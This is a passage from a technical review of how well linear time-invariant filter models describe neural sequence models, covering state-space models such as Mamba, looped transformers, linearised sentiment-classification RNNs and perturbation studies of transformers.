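For white noise with a variance of 1, the mean squared error is provably at least 1 − S/(K+1), where S is the number of values in the state and K is the delay. With 16 values and a delay of 100, the error is at least 0.84, compared with 1 for a filter that always outputs zero.

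Their proof uses rational functions, but a shorter argument gives the same bound.

1. Fix the decay factors a_1 to a_S. For white noise, the error is the sum of the squared differences between g and the ideal response. Let F_k be the largest reduction in error, compared with a filter that outputs zero, that any choice of b can achieve for delay k. The smallest error is then 1 − F_k.
2. The possible impulse responses form a space of S dimensions, so F_0, F_1, F_2 and so on add up to S.
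3. F_k cannot rise as the delay grows. Deleting the first value of a sum of geometric sequences leaves another sum with the same decay factors, so any filter for delay k + 1 provides an equally good or better one for delay k.
4. Each of the first K + 1 terms is therefore at least F_K. Together they are at most S, so F_K is at most S/(K+1).

The bound holds even if every number in the state has unlimited precision. A small recurrence can still reproduce inputs from many steps earlier if a blurred copy is good enough. François and colleagues construct a filter whose response peaks around delay K, with a width proportional to K/S. It delays slow changes in the input correctly but blocks fast ones.

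Slowly varying inputs are easier to recall for the same reason. If the correlation between neighbouring inputs is ρ, the lower bound on the error becomes 1 − 3S/(K(1−ρ)), or zero if that is negative. With 16 numbers in the state and a delay of 1,000, the bound is 0.98 for white noise and 0.52 for ρ = 0.9. Audio samples usually resemble their neighbours, so they are closer to the second case.

### Letting the input set the coefficients

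A fixed filter gives an irrelevant input the same weight as an important one. Mamba avoids this by calculating B, C and Δ from the current input, and Δ in turn changes how fast the state decays. Gu and Dao show that the simplest version, with one number in the state, is

h_t = (1 − z_t) h_(t−1) + z_t x_t

where the gate z_t lies between 0 and 1 and depends on x_t. A gate near 0 keeps the old state and ignores the input, while a gate near 1 replaces the state with the input.

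In this example, the gate is z_t = 1/(1 + e^(−x_t)), the state starts at zero, and the first input is 1. The table shows how much of that input remains in the state for different second inputs. The third input is zero in every row.

| Second input | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

No single impulse response fits all three rows. Scaling also fails, because a pulse of 2 gives an initial state of 1.76, while doubling the response to a pulse of 1 gives 1.46.

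Gu and Dao call such a model "time-varying" because its coefficients change from step to step. If each step's coefficients are fixed at their recorded values, the layer is a linear time-varying system. But the coefficients are computed from the input, so delaying the whole input by two steps also delays the coefficients and the output by two steps. As a map from inputs to outputs, the layer is time-invariant and nonlinear.

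*Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) uses the linear time-varying description to score each token's influence. Multiplying B at a token by every later A up to some position, then by C at that position, gives an impulse response for that particular text. The score is the sum of the response's size over all later positions. In three Mamba models, average scores in the last third of the layers were 6 to 11 times those in the first third.

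The formula leaves out the token's effect on the coefficients. In the one-number example with an input of 1, it gives a slope of 0.73, but the true slope is 0.93 because a slightly larger input also opens the gate further. The six experiments by Mabrok and Zafari are weak evidence that the linear description predicts behaviour, because none of them compared the scores with how the output changes when a token is changed.

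### What selectivity gained

Gu and Dao tested whether input-dependent coefficients help with copying tasks. Ordinary copying has a fixed delay between each item and its copy, so a long enough convolution can solve it. In selective copying, random numbers of irrelevant tokens separate the items, so no fixed delay works. A network of S4 layers reached 18.3% accuracy. Making the coefficients depend on the input raised this to 97.0%, and the full Mamba design reached 99.8%. H3, which combines gates with fixed S4 filters, reached only 57.0%; multiplying a filter's output by a gate does not change what the filter has already stored.

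Another task required the model to recall which token had followed a given token earlier in the sequence. The researchers trained Mamba on sequences of 256 tokens, and its accuracy remained perfect on sequences of about a million. No other method they tried worked beyond twice the training length.

Selectivity also helped with ordinary text. In models of about 350 million parameters, it lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 10.93 to 8.71. Making only Δ selective lowered it to 9.81, just over half of the gain. Enlarging the state from 1 to 16 numbers per channel barely helped when B and C were fixed, but lowered perplexity by about 1 when they were selective and the model could control what entered the state.

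Gu and Dao warn that selection can hurt performance on continuous signals, where fixed LTI layers may still work better. However, their selective model, Mamba, beat an S4-based model at generating speech.

Selectivity cannot remove the limit imposed by a fixed-size state. To copy a random string, a model must end up in a different state for every possible string, so it needs at least as many bits of state as the string contains. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove this for any update rule, linear or not. The limit can still be high. They calculate that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

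In practice, Mamba fell behind well before that. Jelassi and colleagues trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters, and transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. When training covered only strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero on strings only slightly longer. The million-token result is consistent with this, because that task required the model to keep one association and discard the rest.

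### Hybrids with attention

Attention keeps information about every earlier token instead of using a fixed-size state. Many recent language models combine attention with recurrent layers. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Griffin, Samba, Zamba and Falcon-H1 as examples, and *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) cites the newer Olmo Hybrid.

Hybrids often use "linear attention" as their recurrent part, but it is not an LTI filter. Each token adds the product of two vectors, a key and a value, to the state, and a third vector, the query, reads the state out. The update is linear in the state, but the output is not linear in the input. If all three vectors are proportional to the input and nothing rescales them, doubling the input multiplies the output by eight. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) contrasts linear attention with S4, whose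 maps into and out of the state do not depend on the data.

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) traces how linear and ordinary attention work together when a hybrid model retrieves something from its context. The linear-attention layers carry the target of the search in their state and build the vector from which ordinary attention forms its query. Ordinary attention then performs the lookup. An error in a filter model of the linear-attention layers could therefore change which token ordinary attention retrieves, so a small error in the state could become a large one in the output.

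### Parcae and the linear part of a loop

Parcae applies a linear recurrence across loops through the same block of layers. Prairie and colleagues write the update as

h_(t+1) = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e)

where e is the encoded text, fixed across loops, and R is the nonlinear remainder, equal to the block's output minus its input. The equation is exact until they drop R to obtain the filter.

Earlier designs did not guarantee that this filter would be stable. Some added e directly to the state, which makes A the identity matrix, with a spectral radius of exactly 1. Without R, the state would grow by the same amount on every loop. Others learned A without constraint, so nothing kept its radius below 1 in the runs that diverged. Parcae makes A diagonal and calculates each entry as the exponential of a negative number, so every entry stays between 0 and 1 throughout training.

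Prairie and colleagues compared five learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the weights. The baseline converged only at the lowest, 0.0002. A version that normalised the residual stream also converged at 0.0004, and Parcae converged at all five, up to 0.001.

Parcae differs from the baseline in more than its constraint on A. Once the researchers constrained A, the 140-million-parameter model converged, but its loss was 2.97 after eight loops and 8.99 after one. Varying the number of loops separately for each training sequence cut the one-loop loss to 3.38. In larger runs, the loss still jumped after about 170,000 steps until the researchers normalised e. The radius of A therefore accounted for one major cause of instability but not the others.

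### Dropping R is not a Taylor linearisation

A Taylor linearisation around a fixed point would keep the slope of R, so the matrix governing small disturbances is A plus the Jacobian of R with respect to the state. Suppose there is a single state variable, A is 0.5 and the slope of R is 0.7. The sum is 1.2, so small disturbances grow, although the filter without R is stable. If A is 1.1 and the slope is −0.4, the sum is 0.7 and small disturbances die out, although the filter without R is unstable.

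The filter is a better guide to what happens when the state is very large. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, studied a small variant of Parcae and proved that R stays below a fixed size however large the state becomes, because the block normalises its inputs. The state must therefore stay bounded if every entry of A is below 1. If A = 1.1 and e and R together contribute at most 2 on each loop, any state above 20 grows forever, because the linear part adds more than 2 each time. This is why the radius of A can predict explosions even though the calculation leaves out most of the network.

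A bounded state may still never settle. Buehlmaier found that some randomly initialised models had not settled after 20,000 loops, even with A below 1. When models with the same A for every channel did reach a fixed point, the full Jacobian had a spectral radius below 1, but a single loop could still enlarge some disturbances. The spectral radius moved closer to 1 as A did. The models were at most 256 numbers wide, far smaller than Parcae.

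Each time step of this filter is one loop. In Parcae, A acts on each token position separately, and only the attention inside R moves information between positions. The filter can describe how a disturbance on the third loop fades by the eighth, but not how the tenth word of a prompt affects the fiftieth. Because e is constant, the experiments never tested the filter's response to a changing input.

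Knowing that a model is stable also does little to predict its answers. Buehlmaier trained small models on a task that required them to carry information from loop to loop. With a fixed number of loops, they learned it about as well with A frozen at 0 as with a learned A. The filter has no memory of earlier loops when A = 0, so R must have carried the information. When the number of loops varied during training, models with A frozen at 0.5 still learned the task, while those with A frozen at 0.02 or 0 did no better than chance. One model's fixed point was more stable after training than before, but the model answered correctly only within a few loops of the number used in training and stopped doing so as it settled.

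Prairie and colleagues found that as the number of loops increased, Parcae's loss fell towards a limit along an exponential curve, much as a stable filter approaches its settled output. But they fitted the rate of that curve to measured losses and did not calculate it from A.

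## Recurrent networks tested against their linear approximation

Ordinary recurrent networks do not contain exact LTI filters. To describe one as a filter, a researcher has to linearise the trained network or fit a linear model to it, then compare this approximation with the network's behaviour. Two studies, from 2019 and 2020, did this in detail for sentiment classification, in which a network processes a review one word at a time and then labels it positive or negative.

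The network applies the same update rule to every word, so the rule is time-invariant, but it may not be additive. If it were, a word's contribution to the final state would depend only on the word and how long ago it came, not on the other words.

### Fixed points and the line attractor

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained four types of recurrent network on three collections of reviews. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. An LSTM is a recurrent network whose gates control how much of its state each input replaces.

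Linearising the network first required finding its fixed points for an input of zero. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review of work on neural computation, traces the method, which has four steps, to Sussillo and Barak.

1. Define q = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖², where F is the update rule and N is the number of units in the state. This is the average squared change per unit in one step without input, so it is zero at a fixed point.
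2. Start from a state that the network visited while processing a review, and adjust it numerically to make q as small as possible.
3. Keep the result if q is below 10⁻⁸.
4. Repeat from many other visited states.

This gave about 500 points for each architecture. The threshold also includes slow points, where the state still drifts a little. At such a point, a typical unit can change by at most 0.0001 per word, or less than 0.02 over a 175-word review if the speed stays constant.

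The points lay along a curve, and the network's output depended on where the state was along it. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end and words such as "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. When the researchers started the network from randomly chosen states it had visited and gave it no input, the state almost stopped moving within a few steps.

A curve like this is called a line attractor. The state moves onto the curve from either side, then stays roughly where it landed. Its position along the curve can therefore store a running total of the evidence.

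### The filter at each fixed point

Near a fixed point, the linearised network has the state-space form. The recurrent Jacobian J_rec (slopes with respect to the state) serves as A, and the input Jacobian J_inp (slopes with respect to the input) serves as B. A word x that came k steps before the end of the review therefore contributes

(J_rec)^k J_inp x

to the final state, and the contributions of all the words add up.

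The eigenvalues of J_rec show how long each contribution lasts. Maheswaranathan and colleagues rewrite it as a sum over eigenvalues:

Σ_a λ_a^k r_a (ℓ_a · J_inp x)

Each term describes one mode of the network. The number in brackets measures how strongly the word excites the mode, λ_a^k is the fraction that remains after k steps, and r_a is the direction in which the state moves. In the slowest mode, r_a pointed along the line attractor, and the number in brackets was near zero for neutral words and had opposite signs for positive and negative words.

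Setting |λ|^k equal to e^(−k/τ) gives the time constant

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

which is the number of tokens after which a decaying effect has fallen to 37% of its original size. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two had about 100. The average Yelp review had about 175 words. Over that length, the slowest mode keeps 84% of a word's effect and a mode with a time constant of 100 keeps 17%. Over 5,000 words, even the slowest mode would keep less than 1%, so the line attractor is a good description for reviews but not for much longer documents.

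### One step at a time, then a whole review

Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested the linear model by taking the network's true state at each word, linearising the network around the nearest fixed point and using that approximation to predict the next state. The typical error was around 10% of the length of the state vector.

This result may be weaker than it sounds. If the state has length 10 and a word moves it by 1, a model that predicts no movement also has an error of about 10%. A stricter measure would divide the error by the size of the movement.

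The linear model did much worse over many steps. When the researchers ran it forward without resetting it to the true state, small errors accumulated and its path diverged from the network's. They concluded that a single linearised system could not replace the LSTM in practice. The linear model also classified reviews much less accurately.

The slow mode that retains information about earlier words also retains the linear model's earlier errors, so they add up. Suppose the linear model makes an error of 0.01 in the same direction at every word. With an eigenvalue of 0.999, the total error after 175 words is 1.6. With an eigenvalue of 0.5, the total never exceeds 0.02. Small errors in the slopes therefore make a network with a long memory hard to simulate.

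### Linearising a network and fitting its task

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also trained a linear model directly on the task, and it was only around 3% less accurate than the LSTM. The linearised LSTM therefore failed because its coefficients were wrong for long sequences, not because linear models are too simple to classify reviews.

Linearisation takes the filter's coefficients from the network's slopes at one point, without optimising for a correct answer at the end of a review. Training adjusts the coefficients to make those final answers as accurate as possible. The two methods can give very different filters, just as the best linear approximation to a curve can have a different gain from the curve's slope at zero.

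But the directly trained model is weak evidence about the LSTM, because it learned from the reviews' labels, not the LSTM's outputs. It shows that the task is nearly linear. To predict the LSTM with a filter, one would have to fit the filter to the LSTM's outputs and test it on new reviews.

An even simpler model supports the same conclusion about the task. A bag-of-words model gives every word a fixed weight, adds up the weights and ignores word order. Its running total is the output of an LTI filter:

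y_t = y_(t−1) + β(x_t)

where β(x_t) is the weight of the current word. If the input is a list with a 1 for the current word and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary, this is the state-space form with A = 1. On Yelp, the model classified 93.37% of reviews correctly, compared with 95.05% for the LSTM. On film reviews from IMDB it reached 88.53%, which was better than all four recurrent networks.

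### "Not bad" breaks additivity

Bag-of-words models can't handle phrases such as "not bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, studied how recurrent networks handle them. Their main example is a GRU, another network with gates, trained on the Yelp reviews.

In the first experiment, shuffling the words in each test review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4%, to roughly the level of a bag-of-words model. The network is therefore sensitive to word order, but this does not by itself rule out a filter, because a filter that gives recent words more weight is also sensitive to order.

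Showing that a network is not additive requires testing it on combinations of words. The researchers invented a small language in which "good" scores 1, "bad" scores −1 and "the" scores 0. The word "extremely" doubles the score of the next word, and "not" reverses the scores of the next four. They trained a GRU to keep a running total, and it learned to score phrases in this language correctly.

The paired-pulse test applies directly. "Not" and "extremely" score 0 on their own, so a filter predicts that adding them to a phrase won't change its score. D is the phrase's correct score minus the predicted score.

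| Phrase | Filter's prediction | Correct score | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| extremely good | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| extremely bad | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| not good | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| not bad | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Giving "not" its own weight would not help, because the weight would have to be −2 to correct "not good" and 2 to correct "not bad". Reversing the sign of the second word reverses the sign of D, as it would if the two inputs were multiplied. D stays at 2 for "not the the bad" but drops to 0 when "bad" comes five or more words after "not".

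### What happens inside the network

In the trained network, "good" and "bad" move the state along the line attractor, whereas "not" and "extremely" push it off the line. While the state is off the line, the input Jacobian is different, so the next word has a different effect. The response to an input therefore depends on earlier inputs, much as it does in selective recurrences such as Mamba.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used this change to search for modifier words in the Yelp network. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they measured how much processing the word changed the network's input Jacobian. Most words changed it very little. Large changes came from "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and from less obvious words such as "zero" and "two", which matter in phrases like "zero stars".

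They then measured the network's impulse response by giving it a single "not" or "extremely", followed by padding tokens. The state left the line and returned over 5 to 10 steps. Across all the modifier words, two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in these displacements, with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens.

To check that the modifier directions caused the effect, the researchers removed the state's component along them after every word. The network then lost about as much accuracy as it did when they shuffled the words. Removing a random set of directions had almost no effect. This intervention is stronger evidence than the Jacobians alone, because it changed the network's behaviour in the predicted way.

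The simplest architecture Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested, a "vanilla" recurrent network without gates, barely changed its response to "awesome" or "awful" after a modifier. Shuffling did not hurt this network the way it hurt the gated ones. They suspect that vanilla networks are harder to train, since in theory these networks could implement the same mechanism.

Words near the beginning and end of a review also had extra influence, for different reasons. A positive or negative word's effect on the output started large and settled to a lower level over about 50 tokens. Words near the end counted for more because their effects had not yet settled. A linear filter can also give extra weight to words near the end, if its impulse response starts high and then levels off.

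The extra influence of early words does not fit a single filter. The network started each review in a state far from the line, where it was more sensitive to both positive and negative words, so the same word had a larger effect at the start of a review than later. Moving the starting state out of the modifier directions led to 68 more errors on the test set, or 0.17% of the reviews.

### Adding products to the bag of words

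The next step was to build the modifier effects into a simple model. Each word keeps its ordinary weight β and gets additional weights that apply only after a modifier. In the version with one additional weight, a word contributes

β(x_t) + m_t β_mod(x_t)

where m_t is a signal that jumps when a modifier appears and then decays exponentially. Suppose "bad" has β = −1 and β_mod = 2. With no recent modifier, it contributes −1. Immediately after "not", when m_t is 1, it contributes 1. Once m_t has decayed to 0.5, it contributes 0.

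The signal m_t is the output of an LTI filter whose input marks the positions of modifiers. The model is nonlinear because it multiplies that output by the current word's weight. The result is a product of past and present inputs, like the second-order terms of a Volterra series.

The full version had 400 modifier words, three sets of additional weights, and terms for the beginning and end of the document. Accuracy on Yelp rose with each addition:

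| Model | Accuracy on Yelp |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% |
| With decaying modifiers that rescale the ordinary weights | 94.76% |
| With additional weights after modifiers | 95.40% |
| With beginning and end effects as well | 95.63% |
| GRU | 95.84% |

The best of these models recovered just over 90% of the GRU's advantage over the bag-of-words model. Three sets of weights were a reasonable choice, because three product terms captured 98% of the variation in the GRU's input Jacobian across modifier words, compared with 83% for one term.

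Similar accuracy does not guarantee similar predictions. The extended model learned from labels, as the bag of words did. It misclassifies 4.37% of reviews and the GRU misclassifies 4.16%, so if they misclassified entirely different reviews, they would disagree on 8.5%. The match with the Jacobians makes it more plausible that the extended model works like the GRU, but comparing the two models' outputs on each review would test this more directly.

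### Switching between linear models

When a single linearisation fails, one option is to use several and switch between them. A switching linear model has fixed matrices within each region of the state space, and the matrices change when the state moves into another region.

Such a model is not an LTI filter, even though every piece of it is linear. For example, a system might multiply its state by 0.9 if the state is positive and by 0.5 if it is negative, then add the input. On its own, a pulse of 1 at time 0 leaves a state of 0.81 at time 2, and a pulse of −2 at time 1 leaves −1. An LTI filter would give the sum, −0.19, for both pulses together. This system gives −0.55, because the second pulse makes the state negative and the system then multiplies it by 0.5.

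*From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) shows that a piecewise-linear network needs at least as many linear regions as it has isolated fixed points, because each region can contain at most one. A network that stores three binary values at eight isolated fixed points therefore needs at least eight regions.

The usual method of linearising a recurrent network finds a collection of fixed points but gives no rule for matching them to states, so researchers use the nearest one. Smith and colleagues instead trained a second network that takes the linear model's current state and outputs the point around which to linearise next. They trained it together with the recurrent network, penalising chosen points that were not approximately fixed and differences between the linear model's states and the recurrent network's.

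The resulting switching model ran through whole sequences without corrections. On tasks that required memory or adding up evidence, it had much less error than ordinary linearisation, even though linearisation restarted from the true state at every step.

But training the network and the switching model together can change the network that the researchers want to explain. On the task with three binary values, a network trained in the usual way had stable fixed points for the eight possible memories and unstable ones between them. The jointly trained network had eight fixed points that were only marginally stable. The same change occurred when Smith and colleagues started with an already trained network. On a task that required adding up one of two input streams, joint training left the solution much the same. The switching model's accuracy is therefore evidence about the jointly trained network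 and may not apply to the original.

Smith and colleagues fitted their model to recordings of 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements and found that it did not need to switch between linear systems. One was enough, because the linear model had the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors at every moment of every trial. That system generated activity from an estimated starting state. The result is evidence that the state evolved linearly during these movements, but it does not show that responses to separate inputs would add up.

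### Later uses

*The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) extended the sentiment analysis to more categories. Networks that sorted news articles into three classes had a triangle of approximate fixed points instead of a line. Only the relative scores of the classes matter, so a network needs to store one fewer number than there are classes, which is two numbers for three classes. A given word moved the state by about the same amount anywhere in the triangle, as additivity requires.

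This pattern does not hold for all text classification. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, studied networks that sort requests to a voice assistant into seven types, such as playing music or checking the weather. They found isolated fixed points. Some were stable, and others were saddle points, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others. One small GRU had five stable points and seven saddle points. A filter measured near one of these points may not apply near another.

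Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues found these fixed points with the input held at zero. Real sentences change the input at every word, and the researchers treat the effect of these changes as a separate step of the analysis. The map of fixed points shows where the state would go if the words stopped, but it does not by itself predict how the network responds to a sentence.

Much of the recent work is in neuroscience, where recurrent networks serve as models of brain activity. In *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network*, Abulikemu, Radmard and colleagues (2025) trained memory networks with connections based on individual brain scans from 355 people, 169 of whom had schizophrenia. Networks based on brains with a sharper division between sensory and association areas had smaller maximum Jacobian eigenvalues while holding a memory,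 so small disturbances died out faster. The division was less sharp in the patients on average. The study used linearisation to assess the networks' stability, not to predict their outputs.

*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) studies a network that can oscillate in either of two frequency bands. Linearising the network at the fixed point for each band gave one unstable oscillation, at 27.7 Hz for one band and 34.4 Hz for the other. These predicted frequencies agreed well with the network's rhythms when it ran freely.

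The linear model could not have predicted the size of the oscillations. The eigenvalue for the slower rhythm had a magnitude of 1.008, so in a linear system the oscillation would keep doubling about every 87 steps, but the network's nonlinearity stops the growth.

### Criticism of the method

Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) object in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* that researchers choose the threshold for slow points subjectively. The choices vary widely. *JEDI* (2026), which infers neural dynamics from recordings, uses a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ for a network trained on a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from motor cortex. The choice probably mattered little in the sentiment study, since Maheswaranathan and colleagues got similar results with other thresholds.

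Marraffa and colleagues also argue that a linear approximation is valid only around true fixed points and cannot cover a region that contains several of them. At a slow point, the state keeps drifting even without input, so the linearised equation needs a constant term. The usual analysis drops this term, which is harmless over a short enough time. The inability to cover several fixed points is more serious, and it follows from the same fact about fixed points that requires switching models to have many pieces.

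A further objection is that a line attractor, a continuous line of exact fixed points, is fragile. In the system h_t = λ h_(t−1), every state is a fixed point if λ is exactly 1, but zero is the only one if λ is 0.999. Training is unlikely to produce a λ of exactly 1, so a supposed line attractor may be a curve along which the state moves slowly towards a few fixed points.

Marraffa and colleagues found such a curve in a 100-unit network that makes decisions based on one of two inputs. Earlier researchers had described the network as having a line attractor. With the input on, the curve contained two stable points, one for each decision, and an unstable point between them. A fifth-order polynomial in a single variable reproduced the network's behaviour along the curve with an error of about 3%. A linear equation couldn't reproduce it because it can't have three separate fixed points.

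*Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports a similar structure in GRUs and LSTMs trained to store continuous values. Stable fixed points alternated with saddles. A state left between two stable points would slowly drift to one of them, rounding the stored value. Over long times, the network's response would then not scale with its input. A small pulse could leave no lasting trace, while one twice as large could push the state past a saddle and permanently change the stored value.

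A network can also have fixed points that are not part of its mechanism. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks to add up evidence but penalised them for resembling the usual solution. The new networks stored the total in oscillations. They still had unstable fixed points, but their activity did not run along them as it does in the usual solution. Finding those points would therefore not have been enough to explain how the networks stored the total.

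## Small perturbations in transformers

Transformers move information between tokens through attention, whose formula looks much like a convolution sum. Several researchers have made a small change to one token's vector and measured the effect at later positions. For small changes, the effect is roughly linear but varies from text to text.

### Attention as a weighted sum

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, write the attention step of a language model as

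y_t = Σ_(s≤t) w_(t,s) v_s

w_(t,s) = exp(q_t · k_s / √d) / Z_t

The query q_t is a fixed matrix times the vector at position t. The key k_s and the value v_s are fixed matrices times the vector at position s. The number d is the length of the queries and keys, and Z_t makes the weights at each position add up to 1.

The weights in this sum depend on the input, because the queries and keys come from it. If the weights were fixed, the sum would obey scaling and additivity. If each weight also depended only on the distance t − s, the sum would be a convolution.

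Suppose each token is a single number that serves as both its key and its value, and the query is always 1. Attention then outputs 0.73 for tokens of 1 and 0, and also for tokens of 0 and 1. A linear filter with those outputs would give their sum, 1.46, for tokens of 1 and 1. Attention gives 1, because it takes a weighted average of the two values.

The score q_t · k_s also multiplies one token's vector by another's, as the second-order terms of a Volterra series do. The rest of each layer adds nonlinearity by normalising vectors to a standard size and passing them through a feed-forward network.

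### Delaying a token

Single-token responses can be arranged in a grid, with a column for each position that receives a pulse and a row for each position where the change is measured. For an LTI filter, causality makes every entry above the diagonal zero, and time invariance makes the entries along any one diagonal equal. Only the first property is guaranteed in a transformer. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) derives it from causality, which makes each layer's Jacobian "block lower triangular in token order".

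Relative position encoding brings a transformer closer to time invariance. Llama and Gemma models rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. Rotating both by the same extra angle leaves their product unchanged, so the attention score between two tokens depends on their positions only through the distance between them. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) uses this cancellation to compute layer Jacobians that do not depend on position, but for a context of one token, which can attend only to itself and always with a weight of 1. GPT-2 models lack this property because they add a different learned vector at each position.

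Relative scores alone do not make attention time-invariant, because the causal mask lets later positions attend to more tokens. If all scores are equal, attention at position t averages the first t values. A pulse of 1 at position 1 then produces outputs of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, while the same pulse at position 10 produces 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on. This system is linear but not time-invariant. The difference becomes small far into a text, where moving a pulse from position 1,000 to 1,010 changes its initial effect by about 1%.

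Trained layers also behave differently at different positions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, a layer often cancels part of what the previous layer added. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average number of these cancellations ranged from under 8 to over 12 depending on the token, but was zero for the marker that opens every text. The number rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of context. These averages come from natural text, so they do not separate the effect of position from the effect of content.

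Marro and colleagues argue that attention is invariant to shifts. They give each token a duration, which multiplies its term in the sum, and show that the output depends on the durations but not on where the tokens' time intervals begin and end. In their shift, the whole text moves and nothing is added before it. Delaying a word by inserting ten others before it also changes Z_t and gives every later token more to attend to.

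The same durations allow a kind of scaling test on whole words. Marro and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a sentence consisting of "apple" repeated four times and asked how many fruits it mentioned. As they shortened the words' durations, the model's preferred answer fell from 4 to 3, 2 and then 1. Across 200 counting tasks, they found on average 190% more distinct answers than expected from a model that counts whole tokens. The models therefore responded to fractions of a word, but the experiment did not test whether the effect of shortening two words together equals the sum of the effects of shortening each one.

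A transformer's context is also finite. If the software drops old tokens to make room for new ones, the old tokens' direct influence ends abruptly, at a point that depends on the length of the text.

### A pulse in repeated text

*Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs* (Luick) comes closest to measuring an impulse response in a transformer. Luick multiplied one token's vector by 1 − e at the network's input, then compared the residual stream at each later position and layer with that of an undisturbed run. The experiment ran Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL on a repeating sequence of random tokens, so each token recurred at a fixed distance.

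The size of the response was proportional to e up to about 0.1, so shrinking the vector by 10% had about twice the effect of shrinking it by 5%. The informative result is how far this range extends, because any smooth function responds proportionally to a small enough change.

When the sequence repeated every 64 tokens, the response had a peak 63 positions after the pulse. At that position, the next token is the second copy of the disturbed token. A model can predict it by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed, a behaviour called induction.

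The peak's position therefore depends partly on the text. With a repeat length of 32, the same mechanism should put the peak at 31. An impulse response measured on text with one repeat length would then predict a peak in the wrong place for text with the other, even though the model's weights are the same.

The experiment supports scaling over a limited range, but it did not test the other two properties of a filter:

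- The lengths that Luick measured cannot show additivity, and they test scaling only in part, because a response can double in length while also changing direction.
- Luick averaged the responses along the diagonals of the grid, which combines pulses at different positions. This assumes time invariance, since the average would hide any differences between early and late pulses.

Random tokens are also unusual input for a language model. They make induction easy to see because little else in the text helps predict the next token, but the linear range might differ in ordinary prose.

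The type of pulse may matter as well. These models normalise a vector before each layer processes it, which removes the vector's length. Shrinking a token's vector therefore does not change the input to the first attention step. The shrinking takes effect only when that step adds its unchanged output to the shortened vector, which changes the direction of the sum. A pulse that changed the vector's direction would take effect immediately and might have a different linear range.

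### Adding two pulses

In *Transformer Field Theory*, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026) tested additivity in GPT-2. They gave the model a list of countries and capitals ending in "The capital of Spain is" and measured how far its logit for "Madrid" exceeded its logit for "London". After layer 7, they added one vector to the residual stream at the last token, then another, then both together. The errors in scaling and additivity stayed mostly below 20% over the range they plotted. They attribute some larger errors at very small amplitudes to dividing by a number close to zero.

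Both pulses were at the last token, where the model produces its next-token logits. The experiment therefore tested whether the effects of two changes to the same vector add up, with no delay between pulse and output. It did not test whether the effects of two different words add up.

In another experiment, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez sent pulses into many positions and tracked their effects on later tokens. The response was strongest near the pulse and spread out in deeper layers. With a repetitive prompt, the response rose and fell with the prompt's period. This was similar to Luick's peak, but it occurred in meaningful text. They too averaged the lengths of the responses over source positions.

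A paired-pulse test on two different tokens would need to calculate the discrepancy D from the full vectors instead of their lengths. D may be large when the later token's query strongly matches the earlier token's key, because attention multiplies the two, and disturbing both tokens changes the product in a way that disturbing either one alone does not.

### One impulse response for each text

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, define a quantity that is in effect an impulse response for small changes:

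K(c, τ) = ∂h_(t+τ) / ∂h_t

Here h_t is the vector at position t in a chosen layer, h_(t+τ) is the final-layer vector τ tokens later, and c is the text and the position t. In an LTI filter, K would be the same for every c.

Ostrow and colleagues study the Jacobian lens, an interpretability tool from Anthropic that averages K over many texts and delays. An LTI filter's static gain is the sum of its impulse response, so averaging over delays gives roughly the static gain divided by the number of delays. They also propose a version that multiplies K by e^(−iωτ) before averaging. In filter terms, this measures the average filter's frequency response at ω. In small models that tracked rotating hidden states, this version gave most weight to the states that rotated at the matching speed.

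The average filter may not describe any single text. If a perturbation has an effect of 1 in one text and −1 in another, its average effect is zero. Ostrow and colleagues compared the singular values of the average Jacobian with those of individual Jacobians in four open language models. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its main directions. The average Jacobian had a visibly different profile.

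They also define a measure of agreement between texts, called context coherence. For a given push, average the response over delays in each text. The coherence is then

ρ_c = (length of the average response) / (average length of the responses)

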